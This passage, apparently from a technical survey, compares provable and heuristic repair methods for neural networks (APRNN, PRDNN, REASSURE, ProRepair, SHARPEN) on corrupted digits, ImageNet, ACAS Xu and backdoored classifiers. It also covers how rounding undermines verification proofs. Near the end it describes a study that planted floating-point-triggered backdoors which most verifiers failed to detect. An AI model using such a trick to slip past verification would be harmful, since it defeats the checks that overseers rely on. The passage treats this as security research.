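Fu and Li reduce the number of inequalities by removing those that the region's other borders already imply. In their network, which has three inputs and around 3,000 parameters, only about 3 of 125 inequalities remained on average, and each region added 66 parameters. All 87 repairs together still added more than 5,700 parameters. The saving is probably much smaller for images, because enclosing a region in 784 dimensions takes many more flat borders than in three.

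The largest case Tao and colleagues measured was an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Repairing 500 regions with REASSURE increased the network from 150,210 parameters to 318,075,710, or 2,117 times its original size. Classifying one image then took a minute and used 8 GB of memory on a graphics card. At four bytes per parameter, the weights alone would take up about 1.3 GB.

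PatchPro's linear patches are smaller. On MNIST, each needs 784 × 10 weights and 10 biases, or 7,850 parameters, regardless of the original network's depth. A thousand patches would still need 7.85 million parameters, plus the bounds of a thousand boxes. Adding up all the patches for a label in advance and storing the result would reduce the computation needed for new images, since a sum of linear layers is itself a linear layer.

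Tao and colleagues also measured how long repaired versions of the 784-100-100-10 network take to classify a single batch of 10,000 MNIST images on a graphics card.

| Network | Time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 s |
| Repaired with APRNN | 0.2 s |
| With a lookup table for single images | 0.26 s |
| Repaired with PRDNN | 0.35 s |
| Repaired with REASSURE | Grows with the number of repaired regions |

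PRDNN's second channel takes the same time to run however many points it repairs. REASSURE's running time grows with each repair because it computes every support network for every image. Tao and colleagues plot REASSURE's running time for up to 100 repaired points, on an axis that goes up to 200 seconds.

Switches can be slow too. Tao and colleagues tested a lookup function that overrides the network inside given polytopes. The function stores each polytope only as a list of corners, so it has to solve linear programs to check whether an input lies inside, and its running time rose steeply with the number of polytopes. PatchPro avoids this problem by using boxes, which only require comparing each pixel with a lower and an upper limit. DefEnSyn's programs add almost no running time. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen measured about 0.00003 seconds per image with and without them, because each program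 changes at most ten features, however many images the repair has to cover.

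## Do repairs spread to similar inputs and spare the rest?

The proof for a pointwise repair covers only the listed inputs. Only test data can show whether the repair also fixes similar inputs and preserves the original network's correct outputs on other inputs.

The lookup table from the first section is a useful baseline. It meets the specification in under a second, with no drawdown and no generalization, so it is enough for anyone who only wants the listed images fixed. Changing the weights risks introducing errors on other images, so it is worthwhile only if it also corrects unlisted images.

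### A hundred foggy digits

Tao and colleagues compared APRNN, PRDNN and REASSURE on three ReLU networks for MNIST. The repair set was the first 100 foggy digits of MNIST-C. They measured drawdown on the 10,000 clean test digits and generalization on 9,000 other foggy digits. The original networks classified less than 20% of those 9,000 correctly. Each network's name gives its number of layers and the width of its hidden layers. Drawdown and generalization are in percentage points.

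| Network | APRNN: drawdown | Generalization | Time | PRDNN: drawdown | Generalization | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×100 | 1.28 | 31.53 | 5 s | 2.13 | 23.34 | 187 s |
| 9×100 | 2.72 | 19.13 | 92 s | 9.55 | 9.18 | 11 s |
| 9×200 | 1.38 | 24.69 | 372 s | 3.92 | 6.55 | 15 s |

REASSURE scored zero on both measures for all three networks, so in this test it effectively corrected only the inputs it was given. The linear regions it corrects are apparently too small to contain other foggy digits. It was also very slow, taking 490 seconds on the smallest network and more than four hours on the largest.

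APRNN's repairs generalized best on every network, but the repaired networks still misclassified many new foggy digits. Even on the 3×100 network, accuracy on these digits rose from under 20% to at most about 51%.

Repairs spread further when the new images had more in common with the repaired ones. In another test, Tao and colleagues took five foggy "8"s that the 9×100 network misread and rotated each to seven angles. APRNN repaired 500 points sampled from the shapes spanned by these rotated images. Accuracy on other rotated foggy "8"s rose 48.85 percentage points from 36.53%, with no drawdown. When APRNN repaired the complete shapes instead of the sample, the gain was 60.98 points. However, this task is easier than correcting ten different digits because all the images have the same label.

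### Larger networks and curved activation functions

On ImageNet, APRNN repaired fifty misclassified photographs at a time by editing one late layer. PRDNN ran out of memory on both networks. The "natural adversarial" photographs in the table are unaltered images that ImageNet networks commonly misclassify.

| Network | Photographs repaired | Drawdown | Generalization | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
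| ResNet152 | Foggy | 1.32 | 19.00 | 2,666 s |
| VGG19 | Foggy | 0.02 | 23.00 | 1,918 s |
| ResNet152 | Natural adversarial | 1.33 | – | 2,935 s |
| VGG19 | Natural adversarial | 0.72 | – | 3,671 s |

The low drawdown is impressive for networks of this size, and it was measured on 50,000 photographs. The generalization figures are weaker evidence than those for digits. They come from 200 images, which are the same fifty photographs with lighter or heavier fog, so a gain of 19 points means 38 more correct images. Tao and colleagues didn't measure generalization for the natural adversarial photographs because these have no common feature that a repair could learn.

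APRNN did much worse on networks with curved activation functions. The next table shows its repairs of two 3×100 networks, one with Hardswish and one with GELU.

| Foggy digits repaired | Hardswish: drawdown | Generalization | GELU: drawdown | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 5.54 | 0.05 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 9.15 | 13.08 | 13.24 | 6.49 |
| 50 | 25.61 | 17.53 | 32.60 | 8.66 |
| 100 | 25.28 | 25.44 | 42.21 | 13.80 |

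When repaired on ten or more digits, the GELU network lost more accuracy on clean digits than it gained on foggy ones. Every repair still met its specification and took at most eight seconds, so neither the proof nor the solver revealed the damage. Tao and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

### ProRepair on corrupted digits

ProRepair, the 2025 method that trains the early layers, did better on both measures in tests by Ma and colleagues. They report accuracy on similar inputs after the repair, so I subtracted the starting accuracy to get the gain, which is comparable with the figures above. The table shows the results of repairing 100 digits in a 6×100 network, for fog alone and averaged over all 15 corruptions in MNIST-C.

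| | APRNN | PRDNN | REASSURE | ProRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog: drawdown | 2.64 | 6.88 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Fog: generalization | 33.01 | 6.83 | 0 | 58.73 |
| Fog: time | 159 s | 5.3 s | 2,115 s | 1.4 s |
| All 15: drawdown | 2.85 | 2.53 | 0 | 0.69 |
| All 15: generalization | 4.99 | 1.45 | 0.13 | 12.82 |
| All 15: time | 100 s | 5.1 s | 1,921 s | 1.6 s |

The average gains are small partly because the network was accurate on many of the corruptions before repair. For example, it already classified 94% of digits with a dotted line through them correctly.

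A repair can also lower accuracy on similar inputs. After APRNN repaired 100 rotated digits, accuracy on other rotated digits fell from 81.41% to 77.77%. The same happened with eight of the fifteen corruptions. ProRepair improved accuracy on similar digits for all fifteen.

The gap widened on deeper networks. Averaged over the 6×100, 9×100 and 9×200 networks, accuracy on clean digits fell by 8.97 points with APRNN, 10.39 with PRDNN and 1.76 with ProRepair. APRNN lost 2.85 points on the 6×100 network, so its losses on the other two must have averaged about 12. Yet Tao and colleagues measured losses of 2.72 and 1.38 points after repairs for fog on networks with the same names. The tests used different images and, apart from fog, different corruptions, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Results also depend on who chooses a method's settings, and in both papers the developers' own method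 performed best.

### Backdoors

For each backdoor repair, Ma and colleagues listed fifty triggered images with their correct labels. They tested ResNet18 and VGG networks on four datasets (house numbers, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), each with three triggers (a white square, a faint random pattern and a watermark). That makes 12 cases for each kind of network. The averages below cover the cases each method repaired.

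| Network | Method | Cases repaired | Drawdown | Accuracy on new triggered images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | APRNN | 12 | 12.2 | 12.8% | 672 to 1,748 s |
| ResNet18 | PRDNN | 9 | 14.3 | 16.6% | 2,822 to 23,059 s |
| ResNet18 | ProRepair | 12 | 2.1 | 74.4% | 1.2 to 1.9 s |
| VGG | APRNN | 10 | 62.8 | 19.6% | 142 to 665 s |
| VGG | PRDNN | 12 | 63.2 | 19.1% | 875 to 15,797 s |
| VGG | ProRepair | 12 | 1.6 | 71.2% | 1.3 to 2.3 s |

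Before the repairs, the networks classified about 6% of new triggered images correctly. ProRepair raised this to more than 70% on average, though the average on CIFAR-100 was only 46%.

The VGG results show that a repair can be proved correct on the listed inputs and still ruin the network's accuracy on others. On traffic signs with the faint pattern, APRNN's repair classified all fifty listed images correctly, as proved, but accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 97.6% to 5.4%.

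The case study in the ProRepair section resembles one of the ResNet18 cases, traffic signs with the faint pattern, where accuracy fell by 40.1 points under APRNN and 1.3 under ProRepair. Results differed in other cases, such as the white square on CIFAR-10, where ResNet18 lost 0.7 points under APRNN and 3.1 under ProRepair. But APRNN's repair classified only 30% of new triggered images correctly in that case, compared with 90% for ProRepair's.

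ProRepair's adversarial repairs cover regions instead of single images. When APRNN and ProRepair each repaired one small region on MNIST (fewer than ten free pixels), neither did much harm. APRNN lost at most 1.28 points and ProRepair at most 0.41.

### A Shapley-guided method without proof

Repair methods that give no proof can focus entirely on drawdown and generalization. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one called SHARPEN, which uses Shapley values to choose which neurons to change. A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, measures one member's contribution to a team's result by averaging how much the result changes when that member joins, over all the orders in which the members could join. Computing it exactly is intractable for a large network, so SHARPEN uses a fast approximation called Deep SHAP.

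To repair a backdoor, SHARPEN runs the same triggered image through the faulty network and a clean copy from before the attack. It selects the layers, and then the neurons, whose contributions to the output differ most between the two. An evolutionary search then adjusts the weights of those neurons by trying random changes, scoring them and drawing the next batch closer to the best ones. The score rewards a lower attack success rate and high accuracy on clean images, and penalises large weight changes.

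How well a repair works depends heavily on which neurons it changes. On a VGG13 network with a patch as the trigger, changing the selected neurons cut the attack's success rate by 99.1%, while changing the same number of random neurons cut it by 0.5%.

Sun and colleagues also ran APRNN on the same backdoors. The table shows averages over three triggers per network. All changes are relative to the starting value, so a 10% change from 90% accuracy is 9 percentage points.

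| Network and data | APRNN: attack success | Accuracy | Time | SHARPEN: attack success | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | −96.9% | −3.8% | 315 s | −98.7% | −1.0% | 32 s |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | −99.5% | −21.7% | 189 s | −100.0% | +4.7% | 28 s |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | −83.6% | −0.5% | 1,447 s | −91.9% | −5.3% | 181 s |

SHARPEN removed more of the attack than APRNN on all three networks and kept more accuracy on two, but APRNN kept more on VGG16. Accuracy on traffic signs rose after the repair, which may have recovered some of the accuracy lost in backdoor training. The backdoored ResNet18 networks started at 86% to 88%, whereas the ResNet18 in the adversarial tests, which had no backdoor, started at 98.98%.

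These figures use an easier standard of success than ProRepair's. They count an attack as failed if the network stops giving the attacker's label, even if the new label is also wrong, whereas ProRepair's count only correct labels. SHARPEN also had 1,000 test images to work with, while ProRepair had fifty. SHARPEN's backdoor experiments rely on a clean copy of the network, but an owner who has one could use it instead of repairing the backdoored network.

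### Does the choice of layers explain the gap?

Ma and colleagues attribute ProRepair's low drawdown to editing early layers instead of late ones. If late edits were the main cause of drawdown, they should cause it in every repair that uses them.

Several repairs to late layers lowered accuracy very little. APRNN lost at most 0.72 points on ImageNet after editing one of VGG19's last layers, and PREPARED's last-layer edits for fifty images lowered accuracy by at most 4 points. But one of SHARPEN's repairs did more damage. In a case study on VGG16, Sun and colleagues found that the last two fully connected layers differed most between the clean and the backdoored network, so they repaired those two and two late convolutional layers. The network lost 11.3% of its accuracy, SHARPEN's worst result on backdoors. With the other two triggers, VGG16 lost 2.6% and 2.0%.

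Two methods can also get very different results from editing the same layer. Tao and colleagues report that APRNN and PRDNN both edited the sixth layer of the 9×100 digit network, with drawdowns of 2.72 and 9.55 points respectively. APRNN could also adjust the biases of later layers, which PRDNN could not. PRDNN edited the first layer of the 3×100 network and the second layer of the 9×200 network, and both times did worse than APRNN did with a later layer. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of editing an early layer, because PRDNN's edits leave the on-off pattern of every neuron unchanged, while ProRepair's training can alter it.

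The backdoor comparison also restricted some methods more than others. To save memory, Ma and colleagues let APRNN and PRDNN change only part of one layer (rows 400 to 800 of its weight matrix in VGG, and rows 0 to 200 in ResNet). ProRepair could make small changes to all the early layers. A solver that has to correct fifty images by changing only part of one layer may need to make much larger changes.

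Sun and colleagues' results suggest that APRNN can repair a VGG network without a large loss of accuracy. With a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, VGG13 lost 1.7% of its accuracy in their APRNN repair, while VGG11 lost 49 points in Ma and colleagues' repair. The two tests differ in network size and in what they count as a successful repair, so they don't show which difference caused the gap.

Still, late layers may be a particularly bad place to repair a backdoor. The attack trains the network to give triggered images of every class the same label, so the late features of these images may be almost identical. Suppose two triggered images have the values 1.00 and 1.01 for some feature, and the last layer must give them scores of 0.5 and −0.5. The weight on that feature then has to be −100 and the bias 100.5. A clean image with the value 0.5 now scores 50.5, whatever it scored before. The two triggered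 images still differ in the early layers, so separating them there should take a smaller change. Foggy photographs of different objects probably keep more distinct features, which would explain why late edits did so little harm on ImageNet.

The proxy box doesn't seem to explain ProRepair's low drawdown, since accuracy also stayed high without the box. The optimiser remains a possible explanation because Ma and colleagues didn't try it on the late layers.

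### Vision Transformers

A Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches. Its attention modules combine information from different patches, and its multilayer perceptrons process each patch separately. PRoViT (Nawas et al., 2024), a provable repair method for these networks, tries to limit drawdown by changing the parameters as little as possible.

APRNN relies on the same safeguard, which didn't prevent the 42-point loss on the GELU digit network. That result matters here because most Transformers use GELU. Editing only weights after the last GELU would avoid curved activations, since the output is linear in those weights, but the solver would still be limited to the features the rest of the network supplies.

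Model editing research has similar aims but gives no proof. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) want an edit to correct failures on similar images without changing predictions on unrelated ones, which corresponds to high generalization and low drawdown. Their method first locates the part of the network to edit. It targets errors that arise when some subgroups of images are more or less common in use than in training.

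The best place to edit may depend on the type of module as well as its depth. Many editing methods for Vision Transformers copy techniques from language models and change the MLPs. In *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025) found that the attention modules influence the network's predictions more strongly than the MLPs do.

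## How the cost of repairing a region grows with its dimension

A box with d free inputs has 2ᵈ corners, because at each corner every free input is at either its lower or its upper limit. APRNN's running time is polynomial in the number of corners, so it is exponential in d.

### From five free pixels to sixteen

Tao and colleagues measured how repair time grows with a region's dimension on the 3×100 digit network. In each of five foggy digits that the network misclassified, they let between 5 and 16 pixels vary by up to 0.1. The repaired network had to label every image in the resulting box correctly. With 16 free pixels, the box has 65,536 corners, and a repair took 13,193 seconds, more than three and a half hours.

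Another version of the test divided all the pixels into groups and shifted every pixel in a group by the same amount, so the whole image could change but only in a few independent ways. With 14 groups (16,384 corners), a repair took 18,552 seconds, close to the 20,000-second limit.

The size of the linear program explains these times. To shift the first hidden layer, APRNN imposes one condition per corner on each of 100 neurons. For 16 pixels that makes about 6.6 million conditions, each with up to 785 unknown weights and biases. Ma and colleagues put the memory needed for a region of this size at 200 GB.

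A box that lets every pixel in a 784-pixel image of a digit vary has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶. Faster computers would barely help, because even if running time grew only in proportion to the number of corners, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more pixels in the same time.

Most of these conditions are redundant. If a first-layer neuron must stay on throughout the box, only the corner where its input is lowest matters. But which corner that is depends on the signs of the new weights, so APRNN can't identify it in advance. PREPARED avoids this problem with one extra variable per input.

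### Many pixels but few corners

Since repair time depends on the number of corners, a region in a 784-dimensional pixel space can still be quick to repair. In the previous section's example, the seven rotated images of each "8" are the corners of a polytope that contains all their blends. APRNN repaired all five polytopes in 59 seconds.

Seven points span at most six dimensions, so each polytope is a very thin slice of the space of images. The proof doesn't cover arbitrary small changes to the pixels. It doesn't strictly cover the angles in between either, because blending an upright "8" with one turned by 10 degrees gives a double image, not an "8" turned by 5 degrees. Even so, when Tao and colleagues turned the same five digits in steps of one degree, the repair raised accuracy from 35.77% to 99.30%.

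Earlier methods couldn't repair the full polytopes. PRDNN handles only two-dimensional regions, so Tao and colleagues gave it 3,187 flat pieces sampled from the polytopes. The repair took 3,834 seconds and left violations elsewhere in the polytopes. REASSURE did not finish within a day.

### Two repairs of N2,9

An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so each box has few corners. But some properties cover a large part of the input space, and a single linear function can't produce sensible advice over all of it, so the user has to split the region into pieces.

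Tao and colleagues first repaired N2,9 locally. They cut the regions of properties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 into small boxes and kept 24 that contained known violations. The repaired network had to satisfy the properties and output the same advice throughout each of these boxes. APRNN made this repair in 56 seconds.

Outside the 24 boxes, the repaired network satisfied the properties at all 169,625 test points where the original had violated them, a property generalization of 100%. Its property drawdown, the share of previously correct points that now violated a property, was 0.60%. PRDNN, using 1,368 sampled points, took 848 seconds and achieved 92.58% generalization with 0.45% drawdown.

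A drawdown of 0.60% on a test set of 283,772,487 points means that the repair broke about 1.7 million of them, roughly ten for every violation it corrected outside the boxes. The two test sets may not be equally dense, so this ratio is only a rough guide to how much of the input space became faulty. But it shows that a local repair with perfect generalization can leave a network with more violations than before.

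The global repair avoids this by covering the entire region of every property. Tao and colleagues cut these regions into boxes with sides of 0.13 (each input's full range is about 1) and cut each box into 120 simplices, for a total of 27,600 simplices. APRNN repaired N2,9 in 102 seconds, and the repaired network provably satisfies all five properties wherever they apply.

Simplices suit APRNN well because they have few corners and a linear function can take any combination of values at them. A five-dimensional simplex has six corners, whereas a five-dimensional box has 32, and a linear function's values at six suitably chosen corners of the box determine its values at the other 26.

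The paper doesn't report how often the globally repaired network's advice differs from the original's. This matters because a useless network could satisfy the properties. Properties 1 to 4 restrict only the score of "clear of conflict", and property 8 permits "weak left", so a network that always advised "weak left" would satisfy all five.

### Why APRNN failed on 28 of 36 networks

In 2025, Ma and colleagues compared APRNN with ProRepair on the 36 ACAS Xu networks whose previous advisory was a turn. ProRepair repaired all 36, taking between 0.9 and 21 seconds each. APRNN repaired eight, taking 20 to 26 seconds each. APRNN failed on N2,9, which ProRepair repaired in 7.8 seconds.

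APRNN was the only earlier method in this test, although the abstract describes its eight repairs as the result of "the best existing method". The test did not include PREPARED, which had already repaired 42 ACAS Xu networks for all their properties, or PatchPro, which Chi and colleagues had tested on property 2.

APRNN's failure on N2,9 seems to contradict its earlier success, but the two tests asked for different repairs.

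| | Test by Tao and colleagues | Test by Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | N2,9 | 36, including N2,9 |
| Properties | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 | A stricter version of property 2 |
| Pieces | 27,600 simplices | More than 500 subspaces |
| Memory | 384 GB | 256 GB |
| Result for APRNN | Repaired in 102 s | 8 repaired, N2,9 not repaired |

The clearest difference is the property. If a network ranks "clear of conflict" last, moving it up one place satisfies the original property, but the stricter version requires moving it above all four turns.

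The original property also allows the networks to remain biased towards repeating the previous advice, which was a turn in all 36 cases. The stricter property requires removing this bias throughout the region, so the repair probably has to change far more of each network's behaviour.

The two tests also divided the inputs differently. Properties 1 and 2 share a region, and its published limits imply that it makes up 64 of the 230 boxes in the 2023 test, or 7,680 simplices. In the 2025 test, Ma and colleagues cut this region by hand into somewhat more than 500 subspaces, whose shape they don't specify. APRNN allows kinks only between pieces, so having fewer pieces in the 2025 test gave it less freedom to bend the function.

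The most likely cause of the failures is that the linear programs had no solution, though the paper doesn't say why individual runs failed and gives no time limit. Running out of time or memory is less likely, because APRNN's successful runs were short and in 2023 it had solved a problem with many more pieces in 102 seconds. Ma and colleagues also say they followed APRNN's settings for the largest permitted change to a parameter, 5 in either direction.

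Even so, APRNN might have repaired more of these networks with other settings. If the user had given every piece the same reference point, each neuron would have had to be either always on or always off across the whole region. A constant output that ranked "clear of conflict" best would then have met every condition, if the limit on parameter changes allowed it. Such a repair would have counted as a success in this comparison, although it would be useless in an aircraft.

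The same reservation applies to ProRepair's 36 successes, for which Ma and colleagues report no accuracy because the ACAS Xu training and test data aren't public. A network that always advised "clear of conflict", even on a collision course, would satisfy the stricter property. The results therefore show that ProRepair can find a certified network quickly, but not that its repairs preserve good advice elsewhere.

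### How ProRepair obtained its certificates

ProRepair cuts a region only where its bounds fail, and on N2,9 it ended with 424 boxes. The numbers for all 36 networks form a striking pattern:

| Boxes at the end | Networks |
|---|---|
| 22 to 62 | 4 |
| 101 to 142 | 24 |
| 202 to 268 | 5 |
| 413 to 445 | 3 |

The final counts cluster just above 100, 200 and 400, the thresholds at which ProRepair calls a complete verifier. No run stopped between 143 and 201 or between 269 and 412. This pattern suggests that the complete verifier finished the proof in 32 of the 36 cases, and that linear bounds alone were enough in only four. ProRepair's result on ACAS Xu therefore depends heavily on a tool that is practical mainly for small networks.

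Complete verifiers have become much faster on these networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property, and sets a time limit of 116 seconds for each. Verification originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished, so a repair loop that needs several verifications would have been hard to run.

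VeRe gives no proof, so the 36 successes on safety properties that Ma and colleagues reported for it in 2024 must rest on finite samples of inputs, not on verification of the whole region. They are therefore not equivalent to ProRepair's successes, though the count appears to be the same. VeRe's generalization averaged 99.87%, so about one in 770 unseen test inputs still violated the property.

### Regions with 160 dimensions or more

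In the CIFAR-10 tests by Ma and colleagues, APRNN could repair boxes with up to nine free input values. ProRepair repaired 41 of 50 boxes with 160 free values, each with about 10⁴⁸ corners, which is the basis for the claim that it handles 18 times as many dimensions as APRNN. ProRepair's average time was between 0.9 and 2.1 seconds at every size from 20 to 160 dimensions, and accuracy after repair stayed close to 76.3%.

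On MNIST, ProRepair also repaired 49 of 50 boxes in which all 784 pixels could vary, but each pixel could change by only 0.001, a hundredth of the amount in the 16-pixel tests. The result shows that the number of corners no longer matters, but it doesn't establish that ProRepair can make a digit network robust to changes of 0.1 in every pixel.

APRNN did worse in these tests than in its developers' own. On MNIST boxes with 16 free pixels, it repaired 18 of 20 and took over 12,000 seconds on average. One failure was due to an infeasible linear program and the other to running out of memory. The time agrees with the 2023 measurement by Tao and colleagues, but accuracy fell by up to 20.13 percentage points, compared with less than 0.5 in their test. Both groups used the 3×100 network and let pixels vary by 0.1. Tao and colleagues used foggy digits, while Ma and colleagues used misclassified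 training images, and the two groups may also have chosen different layers.

Ma and colleagues attribute the large loss of accuracy to the number of corners, which they say forces excessive changes to the weights. This is doubtful, since most of the conditions at those corners are redundant. Another free pixel doubles the number of corners, but it lowers a first-layer neuron's smallest input by only 0.1 times the size of one weight. Going from 9 to 16 pixels multiplies the corners by 128 but adds only seven such reductions. The loss probably has some other cause, which neither paper identifies.

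Repairing several boxes at once was harder for APRNN. It struggled beyond 5 dimensions on CIFAR-10 and 11 on MNIST, while ProRepair lost very little accuracy.

### What refinement trades for corners

ProRepair doesn't list corners, but it has to split a box whenever its bounds are too loose. Splitting can bring back the exponential growth, since halving every dimension of a d-dimensional box once produces 2ᵈ smaller boxes.

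In five dimensions, halving every side twice gives 4⁵ = 1,024 boxes, well within ProRepair's budget of 10,000. In 160 dimensions, ProRepair can halve only 13 sides throughout the region, because halving 14 would give 2¹⁴ = 16,384 boxes. Choosing the most important dimensions to split helps, but in most boxes at least 147 others keep their full width. Success in high dimensions therefore depends on bounds that are tight before much splitting. This fits the earlier finding that ProRepair's success rate at 160 dimensions fell from 41 in 50 to zero when it used the least precise bounds.

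ProRepair's refinement is also not guaranteed to reach a definite answer before its budget runs out, whereas APRNN's linear programs always finish given enough time and memory.

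## What the proof covers once the network is in use

The theorems behind provable repair apply to networks that compute with real numbers. A computer stores each weight with limited precision and rounds after almost every operation, so the network in use computes a slightly different function. The difference is tiny, but it can break a constraint that the repair only just meets.

Repairs that minimise the weight change often only just meet their constraints, because the solver changes the weights no more than it has to. In Tao and colleagues' example, the output of N1 at x = −1.5 must be at most 0.1, and the repaired network N2 gives exactly that:

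0.5 × (0.4 × 1.5) − 0.2 = 0.1.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual format for neural networks, the same calculation gives about 0.100000009. N2 therefore violates the property when it runs on a computer, though only by nine billionths. In 64-bit arithmetic the excess shrinks to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The solver can introduce a larger error. APRNN uses Gurobi, which by default accepts solutions that violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶. Wurm adds that repair tools search over continuous weights and round them afterwards, so the weights in the finished network may differ slightly from those the solver found.

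If a classification constraint is met with no margin, two classes have equal scores and rounding can decide the label. This may have happened when Ma and colleagues used PRDNN to correct 50 images in a ResNet18 network with a backdoor. The repaired network met only 98% of the requirements, or 49 of the 50, although a provable repair should meet all of them. Rounding, the solver's tolerance or a software fault could explain the failure.

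An engineer can find such errors on a finite list of inputs by running the finished network on each one, but a region contains too many inputs for this.

### One network, different computers

A network's output can also depend on the computer that runs it. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network's output in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output the network can produce on the computers that run it.

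The two differ because the order of additions affects rounding. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. If it subtracts first, the answer is 1. Graphics cards split long sums into parts and add them in parallel, so the order can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. The result also depends on precision. Worked from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

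Szász and colleagues built a backdoor into a digit classifier and used sums like these to trigger it. One version classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics card with the PyTorch library, classified 0.11% correctly when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

They then tested whether eight verifiers, in ten configurations, would detect the backdoors.

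| What triggers the backdoor | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|
| A different precision | 0 of 10 |
| A different order of additions, easiest version | 10 of 10 |
| A different order of additions, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| A different order of additions, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

The verifiers included DeepPoly, which PatchPro uses for its proofs. The hardest version did not activate in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so those ten failures are a theoretical concern, but the precision backdoor worked in practice.

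These networks contain weights chosen to deceive a verifier, some of them around 2²⁴ or 2⁵³. Ordinary networks don't have such weights, so rounding normally causes much smaller errors. The attack is more relevant to backdoor repair, where Ma and colleagues assume the network comes from a third party. A malicious supplier could add a second backdoor of this kind, and a repair loop could certify the network without finding it.

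More precise verification wouldn't solve the problem. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) points out that a proof in exact arithmetic applies only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which deep-learning libraries don't generally offer. Rounding can also change the shape of an activation function. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does. A verifier that bounds SoftSign by its values at the two ends of an interval could therefore get slightly wrong bounds.

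### What a safety margin costs

The simplest remedy is to demand more than the property needs. Instead of c·f(x) + d ≥ 0, the repair must satisfy

c·f(x) + d ≥ δ

for some margin δ. If δ is larger than all the errors from the solver and from rounding combined, the network in use still satisfies the original constraint.

With a margin of 0.01, N2's outputs at the two repaired points must lie between −0.09 and 0.09. The smallest repair then changes neuron a's weight to −0.36 and the output bias to −0.18, a total change of 0.96 instead of 0.9. As a side effect, the output rises by 0.32 instead of 0.3 for every positive input. A margin above 0.1 would make the repair impossible, because the original limits are 0.2 apart.

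It is harder to decide how large δ must be. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error in a sum of n products is at most about

n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × (the sum of the products' absolute values),

whatever the order of the additions. For a neuron with 784 inputs between 0 and 1 and weights of about 0.05, this gives at most 0.002. The actual error is usually much smaller because many rounding errors cancel. But later layers can multiply the bound, so in a deep network the margin needed for a guarantee may be too large for any useful repair. An engineer could choose a smaller margin based on measured errors, but then the result is no longer a proof about the network in use.

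Szász and colleagues suggest keeping the environment fixed instead. If the network always performs its operations in the same order and with the same precision, a verifier that follows the same steps can give valid bounds. They don't offer such a verifier. The proof would also apply only to particular hardware and software. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error is easier to bound.

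### Checking the verifier's work

A verifier can also contain bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample it reports by running the network on that input, but the user has to trust the verifier when it reports that there are none.

Some verifiers address this by producing a certificate that a simpler, independent program can check. Take the requirement that N1's output be at most 0.6 for all x from −1 to 3. A certificate could list three cases:

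- If x is below 0, then y = −0.5x − 0.5. Since x ≥ −1, y is at most 0.
- If x is from 0 to 2, then y = 0.5x − 0.5. Since x ≤ 2, y is at most 0.5.
- If x is above 2, then y = 0.5.

The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole interval and that the arithmetic is right, regardless of how the verifier found the cases.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes two drawbacks of producing certificates. The verifier Marabou stores its case distinctions as a tree, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons and take up a lot of memory. A verifier must also turn off some of the shortcuts that make it fast.

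One of these shortcuts is abstraction, which replaces the network with a smaller one whose range of possible outputs includes the original's. Elboher and colleagues propose a certificate made of two proofs, one that the smaller network satisfies the property and one that its range of outputs does include the original's. Together they prove that the original network satisfies the property.

For x from 1.5 to 3, for example, neuron b of N1 outputs between 0 and 1. Removing b and replacing its contribution, −0.5b, with the interval from −0.5 to 0 gives an output between c − 1 and c − 0.5. Since c is at most 1.5, this proves y ≤ 1. The bound is too loose to prove y ≤ 0.6, which is also true, so the method would have to restore b and try again. The method produces a certificate only once the smaller network has passed. Elboher and colleagues expect these certificates to be shorter, but their paper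 is work in progress, and they leave the implementation and evaluation for later.

APRNN's repairs are easy to check even without a certificate. A short program can run the corners of each polytope through the finished network using exact fractions, then confirm that every neuron stays on one side of its border and that the outputs meet the constraints. This would also catch violations within Gurobi's tolerance. ProRepair's region proofs are harder to check because they depend on bounds for many boxes and sometimes on a complete verifier. Either check applies only to real-number arithmetic, not to the rounded calculations of the network in use.

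### Older proofs after a repair

When an engineer repairs a network, it may already have other proofs. Wurm says that a patch must be small enough for the rest of the safety case (the evidence that the system is safe) to survive, and defines the repair problem with a limit on the number of changed weights. However, such a limit doesn't ensure that older proofs still hold. N2 differs from N1 in only two parameters, but its output at x = 3 is 0.8, which is above the bound of 0.6 that the certificate above proves for N1.

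The specification of a new repair can include the old properties, though each addition makes the repair harder. Otherwise, the engineer has to verify those properties again after the repair.

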